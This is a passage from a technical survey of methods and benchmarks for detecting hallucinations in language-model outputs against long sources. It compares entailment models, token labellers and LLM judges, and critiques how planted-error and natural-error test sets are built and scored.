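The encoder in the second row comes from *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026). They extended a ModernBERT-style encoder to 32K tokens, then hid words in the second half of each training text that also occurred in the first half, so the model had to look far back to fill them in. In a controlled test, the model retrieved words reliably from up to about 2,000 tokens away and struggled beyond 4,000. So even when a source fits in the window, the model may not be able to use its distant parts reliably.

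*Fast and Faithful* also planted errors in half of 337 responses, in examples averaging about 17,500 tokens. The 32K model had a recall of 0.55, and an 8K model that had to truncate 95% of the examples had a recall of 0.06. The paper attributes the difference to evidence lost in truncation, but a detector that can't see the supporting evidence should flag too many claims, which wouldn't lower its recall. The response comes last in the input, so truncation may have removed the response itself. In that case the comparison is weak evidence for the value of seeing the whole source.

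Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) introduce the two newest models in *Beyond Document Grounding*. The larger one, still a small generative model, lists each unsupported span with a category, such as contradiction or unsupported addition. They built 74,285 new examples from code, tool output and structured documents, planted errors in half of them, and used about 66,000 for training. On answers containing code, the generative model reached a span F1 of 0.602, while the 2025 LettuceDetect model, trained only on RAGTruth, scored 0.172.

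General judges did little better there. A 550-billion-parameter judge scored at most 0.216 because it often flagged correct new code as unsupported instead of checking whether the code followed from the request and the existing files. The model card for LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.54 for that judge and four off-the-shelf detectors. The fine-tuned model has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on planted errors of the same kind.

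A token labeller with only two labels can't distinguish a contradicted claim from an unmentioned one. *Token-Level Truth*, from the open-source vLLM project for running language models, describes a system that adds an entailment model as a second stage. The entailment model compares each flagged span with the source, drops the flag if the source entails the span, and otherwise labels the span as contradicted or unmentioned. The developers had also tried training one model to assign five labels to tokens, but its F1 was only 0.217. Because the second stage checks only flagged spans, it can't recover a hallucination that the token labeller missed.

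### Judge models and CLATTER

A judge model needs only a prompt with the source, the output and a question about whether the source supports the output. It can look for both sentences about the stadium's capacity, work out who "he" is from an earlier page, and search the whole book for the detective's return. How reliably it does this depends on the model and, to some extent, the prompt.

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, tested a prompt that guides a judge through three steps in a single response:

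1. *Decompose.* Split the claim into sub-claims, each of which the source could support or contradict by itself.
2. *Attribute and classify.* For each sub-claim, find the phrase in the source that confirms or disproves it, and label the sub-claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It is neutral if there is no such phrase.
3. *Aggregate.* Accept the claim only if every sub-claim is entailed.

They tried the prompt on four ordinary language models (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and four reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The baseline for ordinary models was a plain prompt with "think step by step" added, and the baseline for reasoning models was to let them reason freely. ClaimVerify contains answers from search engines, LFQA contains long answers to questions,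 and TofuEval contains summaries of interviews. Each dataset supplied 250 supported and 250 unsupported claims, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. The table shows averages over each group of models.

| Models and prompt | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain prompt | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| Ordinary, CLATTER | 0.742 | 0.822 | 0.762 |
| Reasoning, free | 0.709 | 0.830 | 0.750 |
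| Reasoning, CLATTER | 0.761 | 0.844 | 0.797 |

CLATTER raised the reasoning models' accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points, about twice the gain for ordinary models. On TofuEval, all four ordinary models did worse with it. The gains were largest for the two reasoning models with the weakest baselines, QwQ (5.7 points) and DeepSeek-R1 (5.2). O4-mini gained 3.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 1.0. Newer and stronger judges may need the guidance less, though results from four models are only weak evidence of this.

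Most of the benefit seems to come from looking for evidence. Eliav and colleagues added the components one at a time on a smaller sample of 100 claims per dataset. Decomposition alone lowered average accuracy by about 0.8 points, which fits the finding with MiniCheck that splitting sentences doesn't reliably help. Also separating "neutral" from "contradicted" raised accuracy to 0.8 points above the baseline, and adding the request for evidence raised it to 2.3 points above. In a manual review of two reasoning models, the share of sub-claims with correctly identified evidence rose from about 0.70 under free reasoning to 0.97 or more.

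Splitting a claim can also hide an error. Suppose a source mentions two people called Ann Jansson, a footballer and a race walker who won a medal, and the claim is that the footballer won it. The source supports both "Ann Jansson is a footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal", but the claim is false. The CLATTER prompt therefore has the judge check combinations of sub-claims as well. In the manual review, the models did this check but never found a contradiction with it. A long novel with many characters would give models more chances to confuse people in this way.

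The rules also work badly for claims that something is absent from the source. No phrase in the book confirms that the detective never returns, so a judge that follows the rules strictly will mark the claim neutral and reject it, even if it is true. A judge reasoning freely could accept it after reading to the end. The three datasets are a weak test of this problem because they come from the collection used to test MiniCheck, where the documents are fairly short.

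### Long inputs and biased judges

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models verify claims less accurately as the input grows, and that accuracy depends on where the evidence appears. The size of the drop varies by model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), models chose the better of two responses to a long text. Kev-4B, a small model built for such decisions, chose correctly 78% of the time at 4K tokens, but its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8K. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% up to 64K, although there were very few examples at that length. Choosing between two responses is easier in one respect than checking a single output, because the judge can use their differences to decide where to look.

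Retrieval can shorten the input. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a judge given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims kept 98% of its recall on RAGTruth. But RAGTruth's sources are short, and finding the relevant tenth of a book is harder. *LongNovel* (2026) used retrieval on longer texts to cut a judge's input from 100K tokens to about 59K. The judge then can't check claims that depend on the whole text.

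Judges also have biases that are unrelated to the source. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists three: favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own answers (self-preference). This kind of position bias arises when a judge compares several answers, so it shouldn't affect a check of a single output, but self-preference could if the same model writes and checks the summary.

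A judge model's preference for its own answers may depend partly on whether it is told who wrote them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints that models had selected, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when no author was named, but judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Leaving out the author's name is an easy precaution, though a judge might still favour its own style in ordinary prose.

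Extra material in the prompt can mislead a judge as well. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check summaries against news articles, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. When they added a correct reference summary to the prompt, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618. The judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%, probably because it treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported.

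### Small models or judges

The table compares the designs for a source of *S* chunks and an output with *C* claims.

| Design | Work per check | Location of the error | In-domain training | Main weakness on long sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise entailment | *S* × *C* short passes | Claim or sentence | Usually none | Scattered evidence and false matches |
| One vector per chunk | *S* short passes, plus a few for the output | None | Needed | Detail lost in the vectors |
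| Token labelling | One long pass | A few words | Needed | Weak use of distant evidence |
| Judge model | One long pass, plus written reasoning | Sub-claim with quoted evidence, if the prompt asks | None | The judge's own long-context ability |

The time and money needed for a long pass vary widely. The *Fast and Faithful* encoder processes 24K tokens in 63 milliseconds. At the prices Kumar and colleagues list, a judge's input costs $0.30 per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $5 for Claude Opus 4.8. Reading a 100,000-token source once therefore costs $0.03 or $0.50, and checking 20 claims in separate calls would cost $0.60 or $10, before any discount for repeated input. CLATTER costs more because the judge writes out its reasoning.

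The most obvious argument for small entailment models is their low cost, which matters especially to a service that has to check every answer before a user sees it. A small model with fixed weights also gives essentially the same score each time it checks the same answer. A company that can tolerate false alarms can lower the score threshold for flagging an answer, whereas many LLM judges return only a verdict. Small classifiers also can't favour their own outputs, as an LLM judge might, because they don't write any.

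Entailment models can be as accurate as an LLM judge on some material. Kumar and colleagues built a detector around DeBERTa-v3-large that links each claim to sentences in the source. On grounded answers, its recall was 0.927, compared with 0.915 for an LLM judge, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms.

On summaries, however, the same detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.522, close to chance. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to paraphrase, which makes up most of a good summary of a long document. The failure may be partly specific to their design, since SummaC used an entailment model and did much better on news summaries. Still, a judge has an advantage when the wording of the output is far from the source, or when the support for a claim comes from several chapters. It can also explain its verdict and work on a new kind of document without training data. A user can switch to a stronger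 judge as soon as one appears, whereas a fine-tuned detector has to be retrained to improve.

That argument assumes the judge uses the source. Kumar and colleagues found that, across eleven collections of claims, giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The gap between the cheapest and the most expensive judge was much smaller than this gain. On long-document summarisation, though, the source raised accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. They suspect the judge couldn't use a source that long. If so, a judge can have the whole document in its context window and still decide mostly on how plausible the summary sounds.

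## Tests on errors planted in long texts

Somebody has to read a novel to find the natural errors in a summary of it. Planting errors is much cheaper. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) estimates that a machine-written claim about a book costs $0.05, compared with $1.70 for a claim written by someone who has read it. At the lower price, researchers can make enough examples to train a detector as well as test one.

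### How test-makers plant errors

Older methods use rules to create errors. In work from 2020 that *LongNovel* describes, researchers produced false summaries by swapping one name for another or inserting a negation. Most test-makers now prompt a language model to write the errors, as in HaluEval, a well-known collection of short texts, and the hallucination tasks in BAMBOO.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o two prompts. One asks for an invented sentence and should produce an unmentioned claim, and the other asks for a rewritten sentence and should produce a contradicted claim. *LongNovel* uses eight prompts, one for each type of error. Two annotators checked part of the test set, and the last column of the table shows their agreement on each type as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

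| Type | Change to the summary | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A different name, or subject and object trade places | 0.95 |
| Number | A different quantity, age or sum | 1.00 |
| Relation | A teacher becomes a father, for example | 1.00 |
| Logical inversion | A positive statement becomes negative, or the reverse | 0.88 |
| Event | A different verb or outcome | 0.91 |
| Temporal | Two events trade places in time | 0.82 |
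| Causal | Cause and effect trade places, or unrelated events become cause and effect | 1.00 |
| Fabrication | One invented sentence | 1.00 |

One of the paper's examples comes from the opening of *Sense and Sensibility*. In the faithful summary, Fanny persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing, and Elinor becomes attached to Edward Ferrars. In the hallucinated version, Fanny persuades him to provide for them "generously", and Elinor becomes attached to Robert instead of Edward.

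The prompts are also designed to keep the errors from being too obvious. The fabrication prompt calls for a deceptive error and bans words such as "again" and "afterward", which might give away an inserted sentence. The temporal error prompt instructs the model to report failure if the summary doesn't contain two events in sequence.

### One altered sentence in a chapter summary

Liu and colleagues built their dataset from BookSum, a collection of books with summaries by human experts. They altered each chapter summary with 50% probability and chose one of the two prompts at random. This gave 5,653 examples for training, 854 for development and 950 for testing.

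Nobody checked the altered summaries against the chapters, because that would have taken too much reading. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity instead, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. For a text of *N* words *w*ᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*w*ᵢ))

Average perplexity under a small Llama model fell from 18.52 to 18.26 after the alterations. The researchers took this as a sign of high quality. The drop suggests that the altered summaries read smoothly, but it can't show that the new sentences are unsupported. It may even be a bad sign, because if GPT-4o's sentences are more predictable than those of BookSum's human writers, a detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style.

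The table gives the results, with one column added. The last column is the balanced accuracy that follows from each detector's precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy, reported | Balanced accuracy, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (long-document encoder) | 0.484 | 0.706 | – | 0.507 |
| Longformer (long-document encoder) | 0.479 | 0.875 | – | 0.500 |
| AlignScore | 0.501 | 0.600 | – | 0.525 |
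| RefChecker (GPT-4o-mini, claim by claim) | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 0.531 | 0.787 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 0.545 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.585 |

The figures in the bottom row are inconsistent. According to the paper, 52% of the 950 test summaries are hallucinated, which is 494. A recall of 0.732 then means about 362 true positives, and a precision of 0.545 means about 302 false positives among the 456 clean summaries. These counts give a specificity of 0.34 and a balanced accuracy of 0.535, far below the reported 0.672.

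The positive class seems to have 455 of the 950 members, or 48%, not 52%. All six recalls, given to two decimal places, match whole numbers divided by 455 (73.19% is 333/455, for example), and no count that rounds to 52% of 950 fits them all. Either the paper's table of dataset statistics swaps the two shares, or the scores treat clean summaries as the positive class. With 455 positives, the recalculated balanced accuracies of GPT-4o-mini and RefChecker match the reported ones exactly, but that of Liu and colleagues' model comes out at 0.585.

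The model's reported Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.26 doesn't fit either. If *p* is the share of positives and *q* the share that the detector labels positive, then

MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)))

Since *q*(1 − *q*) is never more than 1/4 and *p* is close to one half, the square root can't be much below 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.672 therefore requires an MCC of at least 0.34, but the precision and recall imply an MCC of 0.18. The three sets of figures may come from different thresholds or different versions of the model, or one of them may be a mistake. The paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

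The model's lead over GPT-4o-mini could therefore be ten percentage points or only one. A one-point lead would be well within sampling error, since each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The model also had the advantage of training on 1,000 examples with errors planted in the same way. If clean summaries are the positive class, the model caught only 44% of the hallucinated ones and GPT-4o-mini caught 36%.

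None of the detectors did well. The best F1 in the table, GPT-4o-mini's 0.63, is below the 0.65 that labelling every summary positive would give with 455 positives. The other long-document encoders were at chance, even though Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same data.

### Whole novels

*LongNovel* (2026) extends the source to 100,000 tokens, using texts from BookSum and 29 Chinese novels. Sixteen annotators with a background in Chinese literature summarised the novels in units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. The researchers joined consecutive units into sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens. They joined the matching summaries too, and had Gemini 3 Pro compress them to between 900 and 1,500 words.

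Only 156 of the 600 test cases contain planted errors. Another 212 are compressed human summaries, which count as clean. The remaining 232 are ordinary summaries written by three models, so any errors in them are natural. Other models labelled these 232 summaries. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave a score with reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash then chose the label. Half of the 600 cases are hallucinated. If those 300 include every case with planted errors, the other 144 or so contain natural errors.

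Two annotators then checked 204 of the test summaries, with an agreement of 0.90. They saw each hallucinated summary next to a clean counterpart, whereas the detectors had the harder task of judging each summary alone. The labels of the other model-written summaries may depend on the three labelling models, so a detector that makes the same mistakes as those models would get credit for them.

The table shows balanced accuracy by source length. Each of the two shorter lengths has 200 cases, and each longer length has 100.

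| Detector | 16K | 32K | 64K | 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned without planted errors | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on all the data | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

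Some scores fall well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing because *LongNovel* counts an answer without a valid score as wrong, whichever label was correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.000 at 64K and 100K because it either repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one it was given. At 100K, MiniCheck-7B passed 62% of the clean summaries and caught none of the hallucinated ones, probably because it accepted every summary for which it produced a usable answer. These low scores reflect real failures, but they are weak evidence of how well the models can compare a summary with a novel.

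The paper reports a downward trend with length, but the trend is much less clear for the three commercial models in the table. At 100K, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.58 to 0.76) includes its 16K score of 0.755, and the interval for GPT-5.2-chat (0.65 to 0.82) also includes its 16K score. DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better on the longest sources than on the shortest.

The cases at each length come from different stretches of text, the summaries get longer as the texts do, and planted errors make up 61% of the hallucinated cases at 32K but only 40% at 100K. Even a clear trend in these scores might therefore have a cause other than length.

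One of the failures does look like a long-context problem. In a Chinese historical novel, the emperor takes 40,000 troops to put down a rebellion, while another 70,000 go to a different war. In the summary, he sends 70,000 against the rebels. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave this summary the maximum score, even though the source was only about 16,000 tokens long. Both numbers appear in the source, so to catch the error the model had to match each one to the right campaign.

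### Prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects in *LongNovel*. At 100K, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.75, lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.67 to 0.61, and barely changed GPT-5.2-chat's. With 100 cases, differences of this size could easily be noise. The order of the novel and summary in the prompt had a larger effect on some models. When the summary came before the novel instead of after it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.68 to 0.40 at 64K, while GPT-5.2-chat's fell by only 0.03.

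The retrieval method splits the summary into pieces of about a sentence and compares each with a matching part of the novel. If a piece fails, the judge checks it again against the full text, and if it fails again, the whole summary fails. GPT-5.2-chat gained one or two points with this method. DeepSeek-v3 fell to 0.50 at 100K because it flagged nearly every summary. The share of clean summaries it passed dropped from 98% without retrieval to 8% with it.

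Small error rates add up here too. A 1,500-word summary might have 75 sentences. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct sentences, and its errors are independent, only 0.97⁷⁵, or about 10%, of error-free summaries will pass.

Fine-tuning helped much more. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.76 at 100K tokens, compared with 0.48 for the original model, even though its training sources were about 16K or 32K tokens long. It still tended to pass summaries, correctly passing 98% of the clean ones but flagging 54% of the hallucinated ones.

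The planted errors seem to account for much of the gain. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on model-written summaries without planted errors, it scored 0.577 at 16K, compared with 0.773 after training on the full dataset. *LongNovel* concludes that the planted errors are high-quality training data. However, the full dataset is also almost three times as large, and the same eight prompts produced the planted errors in both the training and test sets. The model may have learned to check summaries, or only to recognise the kind of errors those prompts produce. Separate scores for planted and natural errors would help distinguish these possibilities, but the ablation reports only the combined score.

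### The same answer in a longer filing

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, plant errors in answers about US financial filings. They start with a short source and lengthen it afterwards. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a chunk of about 500 tokens from a filing, such as an annual report.
2. Have Llama-3.3-70B write a faithful answer and a hallucinated answer to a question about it. Human experts check a subset.
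3. Surround the chunk with real filing text until the source has between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens, with the chunk at the beginning, middle or end.

In PHANTOM, the question and the answers stay the same as the source grows, so a drop in accuracy is much easier to attribute to length than it is in *LongNovel*. Ji and colleagues found that detection got worse as the sources grew and that off-the-shelf models had severe difficulties on long sources. Fine-tuning on PHANTOM was a promising remedy.

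Adding text after the labels have been fixed can make some of them wrong. An answer labeled a hallucination because it goes beyond the original chunk may be supported by the new text, especially if that text comes from the same company. The chance of this increases with length. Unverifiable claims, which make up about 18% of PHANTOM's hallucinations, seem the most likely to be mislabeled this way. Only 0.8% are contradictions, and the rest misrepresent the source in some other way.

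A more serious problem is that the hallucinated answers are longer than the faithful ones. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared 15,443 pairs and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while half of the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. A rule that flags every answer of at least 28 words would therefore catch all the hallucinations and pass at least half of the faithful answers, giving a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75 without using the filing.

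Hallucinated answers also differ from faithful ones in how much wording they share with the filing. Many faithful answers nearly copy the filing and many others paraphrase it loosely, while hallucinated answers mostly fall in between. In the middle half of hallucinated answers, 24% to 45% of the three-word sequences also occur in the filing. A detector fine-tuned on PHANTOM could learn this pattern along with the difference in length.

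### Pairs of true and false claims

Pham and colleagues reduce such clues by having a model write both versions. Their sources are 479 public-domain novels averaging about 90,000 tokens. Claude first condenses each novel into chapter outlines about a tenth of the original length. It then uses the outlines to write pairs of claims, one true and one false. In one pair, the true claim is that a crew explores a planet by jet boat without landing, and the false claim is that they explore it by landing their spaceship. A detector gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

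In a hand check, 83% of the claims written from outlines had no errors, compared with 27% of those written from the full text of the book. Many of the claims from full text cited the wrong chapters, repeated other claims, or revealed where the evidence was.

Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on new pairs of the same kind. Pham and colleagues also tested the model on NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs that people wrote about recent novels they had read. Its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 32.2%, not far above guessing. Some of what the model learned therefore transferred, but its accuracy on planted errors was much higher than its accuracy on claims written by human readers. Pham and colleagues think the human-written claims depend on small details that an outline leaves out.

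### The assumptions behind a planted label

When errors are planted, the test-maker knows where each error is, what type it is and how long the source is, and can vary one of these while keeping the others fixed, or compare detection rates by type. GPT-5.2-chat correctly identified 83% of the number errors in *LongNovel* but only 36% of the temporal ones. Natural errors rarely occur in proportions that suit such comparisons. But the label on a planted error is correct only if the original text had no errors and the edit introduced an unsupported claim, and the score measures how well a detector compares the text with its source only if the edit leaves no other clue.

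The examples that Liu and colleagues print raise doubts about all of these points. In one original summary, of a chapter of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, a human expert wrote that Philip of Macedonia defeated Carthage. In the book, the Thebans make Philip their captain and lose their liberty to him, while the Carthaginians suffer at the hands of their own mercenaries. If other summaries like this one went into the clean half of the dataset, a detector that caught their errors would lose points for false alarms.

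In another example, GPT-4o had to add made-up information to a summary about fortified cities. It added that a well-designed urban area can be a formidable defence, with "strategically placed fortifications and supply depots". The original summary already mentions moats, walls and public warehouses, so the sentence labelled as a hallucination is more of a paraphrase.

Hand checks suggest that faulty test items are not rare. Pham and colleagues checked 66 claims written from outlines and found that 9% were invalid, meaning that the claim was wrong about the book or that the true and false versions did not make a valid pair. Among the claims written from the full text, 11.5% were invalid, often because a claim labelled false was true. Chen, Zhu and Wang asked a model to produce nine kinds of financial hallucination and verified the results with a separate pass. The success rate ranged from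 66% to 100%, depending on the kind.

A detector could also flag some planted errors without the source, because they contradict the rest of the text. In the summary of Machiavelli's view of mercenaries, GPT-4o changed "useless" to "essential" and wrote that readers should always rely on them. The rest of the summary still describes mercenaries as unreliable, lazy and expensive.

A subtler trace appears in the summary about fortified cities. The original has two missing quotation marks and a question that ends in a full stop. GPT-4o was prompted to return the whole text, and it corrected all three mistakes. If it did this regularly, correct punctuation would be evidence of a planted error, and a fine-tuned detector might learn to use it. Training a classifier on the outputs without their sources can reveal such traces. If the classifier scores well above chance on new examples, a detector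 can do the same without checking any claims.

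## Tests on errors that models make unprompted

Natural errors don't have the traces that editing leaves, because the same model writes the faithful and the hallucinated answers. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) collected 800 questions and answers from real users' conversations with chatbots and found hallucinations in 31% of the answers. Those conversations don't come with long sources, so the tests below use questions and documents that researchers chose, which makes the errors less natural.

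### How annotators labelled TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers to questions about a supplied text. The texts and questions come from five existing datasets, which cover web searches, Wikipedia, medical papers, trivia, and paragraphs that call for counting or arithmetic (the DROP dataset). Chen and colleagues put the questions to an unnamed commercial model with more than 150 billion parameters. They kept the questions for which the model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1), because they expected more hallucinations among them. They then gave the same questions to two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

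Because of this filter, the 35% share of hallucinated answers does not estimate how often models hallucinate. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the filter had made the errors easier to detect. They compared answers scoring below 0.01 with answers scoring between 0.01 and 0.1, and each detector's AUC differed by at most about 0.05 between the two groups. But both groups lie below the cut-off, so the check doesn't test detectors on errors worded much like the reference answer.

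Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.46.

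In TRIVIA+, an answer gets the strictest label of any of its sentences, with "contradicted" ranking above "unmentioned". This leaves very few unmentioned answers. The detection rates for each type are consistent with 197 contradicted and 27 unmentioned answers in the test set. TRIVIA+ therefore provides little evidence of how well detectors find claims that the source never mentions. In RAGTruth, such claims are much more common than contradictions.

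### The same detectors on planted and natural errors

Chen and colleagues compared TRIVIA+ with two older test sets. One of them, *HaluEval*, contains planted errors. To produce them, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a short passage, a question and the right answer, and asked for a wrong answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers and chose the more plausible one. In an example from the prompt, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the planted one is "U.S. Highway 70".

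The other set is the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected the answers from six models and had two annotators mark the hallucinated spans. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gives weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures.

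The table compares a Mistral-7B model, fine-tuned separately for each test set, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge. The F1 scores are from the paper. The shares for RAGTruth and the balanced accuracies are calculated from its reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Test set | Hallucinated | F1 from flagging everything | Fine-tuned: F1 | Fine-tuned: balanced accuracy | Judge: F1 | Judge: balanced accuracy |
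|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (planted) | 50% | 0.67 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.825 | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth (natural) | 18% | 0.31 | 0.671 | 0.81 | 0.617 | 0.83 |
| TRIVIA+ (natural) | 35% | 0.52 | 0.663 | 0.74 | 0.694 | 0.77 |

Both detectors have much lower F1 on natural errors than on planted ones. The judge's F1 is lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval mainly because fewer of the RAGTruth answers are hallucinated. Its balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of hallucinated answers, is about the same on both. The fine-tuned detector does get worse on natural errors, since its AUC, which doesn't depend on that share either, falls from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. In this comparison, planted errors are mainly easier for a detector that has trained on planted errors of the same kind.

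The 7-billion-parameter model more likely learned to recognise who wrote the answers than to check them against the passages almost perfectly, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 18% of the same cases wrong. ChatGPT writes every wrong answer in HaluEval, while the right answers are short phrases from an existing dataset. The prompt also lets the wrong answer run about five words longer. If even a few percent of HaluEval's labels are wrong, as hand checks of other datasets with planted errors suggest, a detector that really checked the passages should have agreed with fewer than the 99.6% of labels that this model matched.

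Several other differences between the test sets could contribute to the gap:

- *Source length.* HaluEval passages average 344 characters and TRIVIA+ sources 9,300. But on TRIVIA+ sources under 1,000 characters, the fine-tuned detector still reached an F1 of only 0.725, so length can't be the main reason.
- *Label noise.* Suppose 11% of TRIVIA+ labels were wrong in each direction, which is the error rate for two annotators who agree. A perfect detector would then score an F1 of about 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.89. The fine-tuned detector reached 0.66 and 0.73, so noise of this size could explain part of the gap but not all of it.
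- *Amount of training data.* HaluEval's question-answering part has 20,000 examples, about six times as many as TRIVIA+.
- *Domain.* TRIVIA+ mixes several kinds of question, and its answers are longer and more varied than HaluEval's short phrases.

Training a detector on one set and testing it on another would help separate these. Chen and colleagues leave that to future work.

Testing on natural errors doesn't rule out shortcuts either. In TRIVIA+, 50% of the answers to DROP questions are hallucinated, compared with 14% for the medical papers. A rule that flags every answer to a DROP question and passes everything else would have a balanced accuracy of 0.64 without checking any answer against its source. A fine-tuned detector could learn to recognise DROP's paragraphs, and its balanced accuracy of 0.74 is only 0.10 higher than the rule's.

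### True statements that the source leaves out

HaluEval prompts a model for false answers, but many hallucinations that models produce unprompted are true statements that the source text doesn't support. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found that models are especially likely to miss these. Their benchmark has 1,405 short news summaries, with a written description of each error. Four large models had to list the errors in each summary, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67.

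The researchers sorted 150 missed errors from each model into four types. For all four models, the most common type was a true statement that the article doesn't contain. For example, one summary names the asteroid Ryugu where the article mentions only an asteroid. Annotators then replaced the true additions with similar but false ones, such as a different British city for London. The articles support neither version, but the false additions were caught 88% of the time.

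This is the most direct evidence of how a planted error can be easier to catch than a natural one, because only the truth of the added detail changes. The 88% is somewhat inflated, since the experiment used only errors that had already been missed once, and a second attempt would probably catch some of them even without the change. Those catches are unlikely to account for most of the 88%.

The models also wrongly flagged facts missing from the summary as errors, although the prompt told them to check only what was in the summary. They caught more hallucinated summaries when Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked them to list every error than when asked for a yes-or-no verdict. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

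### Results on longer sources

F1 drops on TRIVIA+'s longer sources partly because a smaller share of their answers are hallucinated. As a baseline, flagging every answer as hallucinated gives an F1 of 0.54 on the medium group (1,000 to 5,000 characters) and 0.44 on the long group, which starts at only about 1,250 tokens. Between the same two groups, the judge's F1 falls from 0.722 to 0.621 and the fine-tuned detector's from 0.702 to 0.504.

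The judge scores 0.19 above that floor in both groups, so there is no clear sign that longer sources made detection harder for it. The fine-tuned detector's margin above the floor shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07. Two versions of SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, are also close to the floor on long sources, at about 0.51.

Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of the examples out of the fine-tuned detector's training data, so it was trained on few of the long sources on which it did worst. If the test set resembles the whole benchmark, its long group should contain only about 55 hallucinated answers, which is too few to measure a difference of a few points.

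*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples and found a different pattern. Some detectors check an output one sentence at a time and flag the whole output if any sentence fails. Others check the whole output against the whole source. The table shows the accuracy of two detectors of each kind on short sentence pairs (SNLI) and on summaries of government reports and medical papers.

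| Detector | Unit checked | Sentence pairs | Government reports | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | Sentence | 0.885 | 0.597 | 0.629 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Sentence | 0.880 | 0.509 | 0.582 |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole output | 0.833 | 0.915 | 0.892 |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | Whole output | 0.699 | 0.943 | 0.911 |

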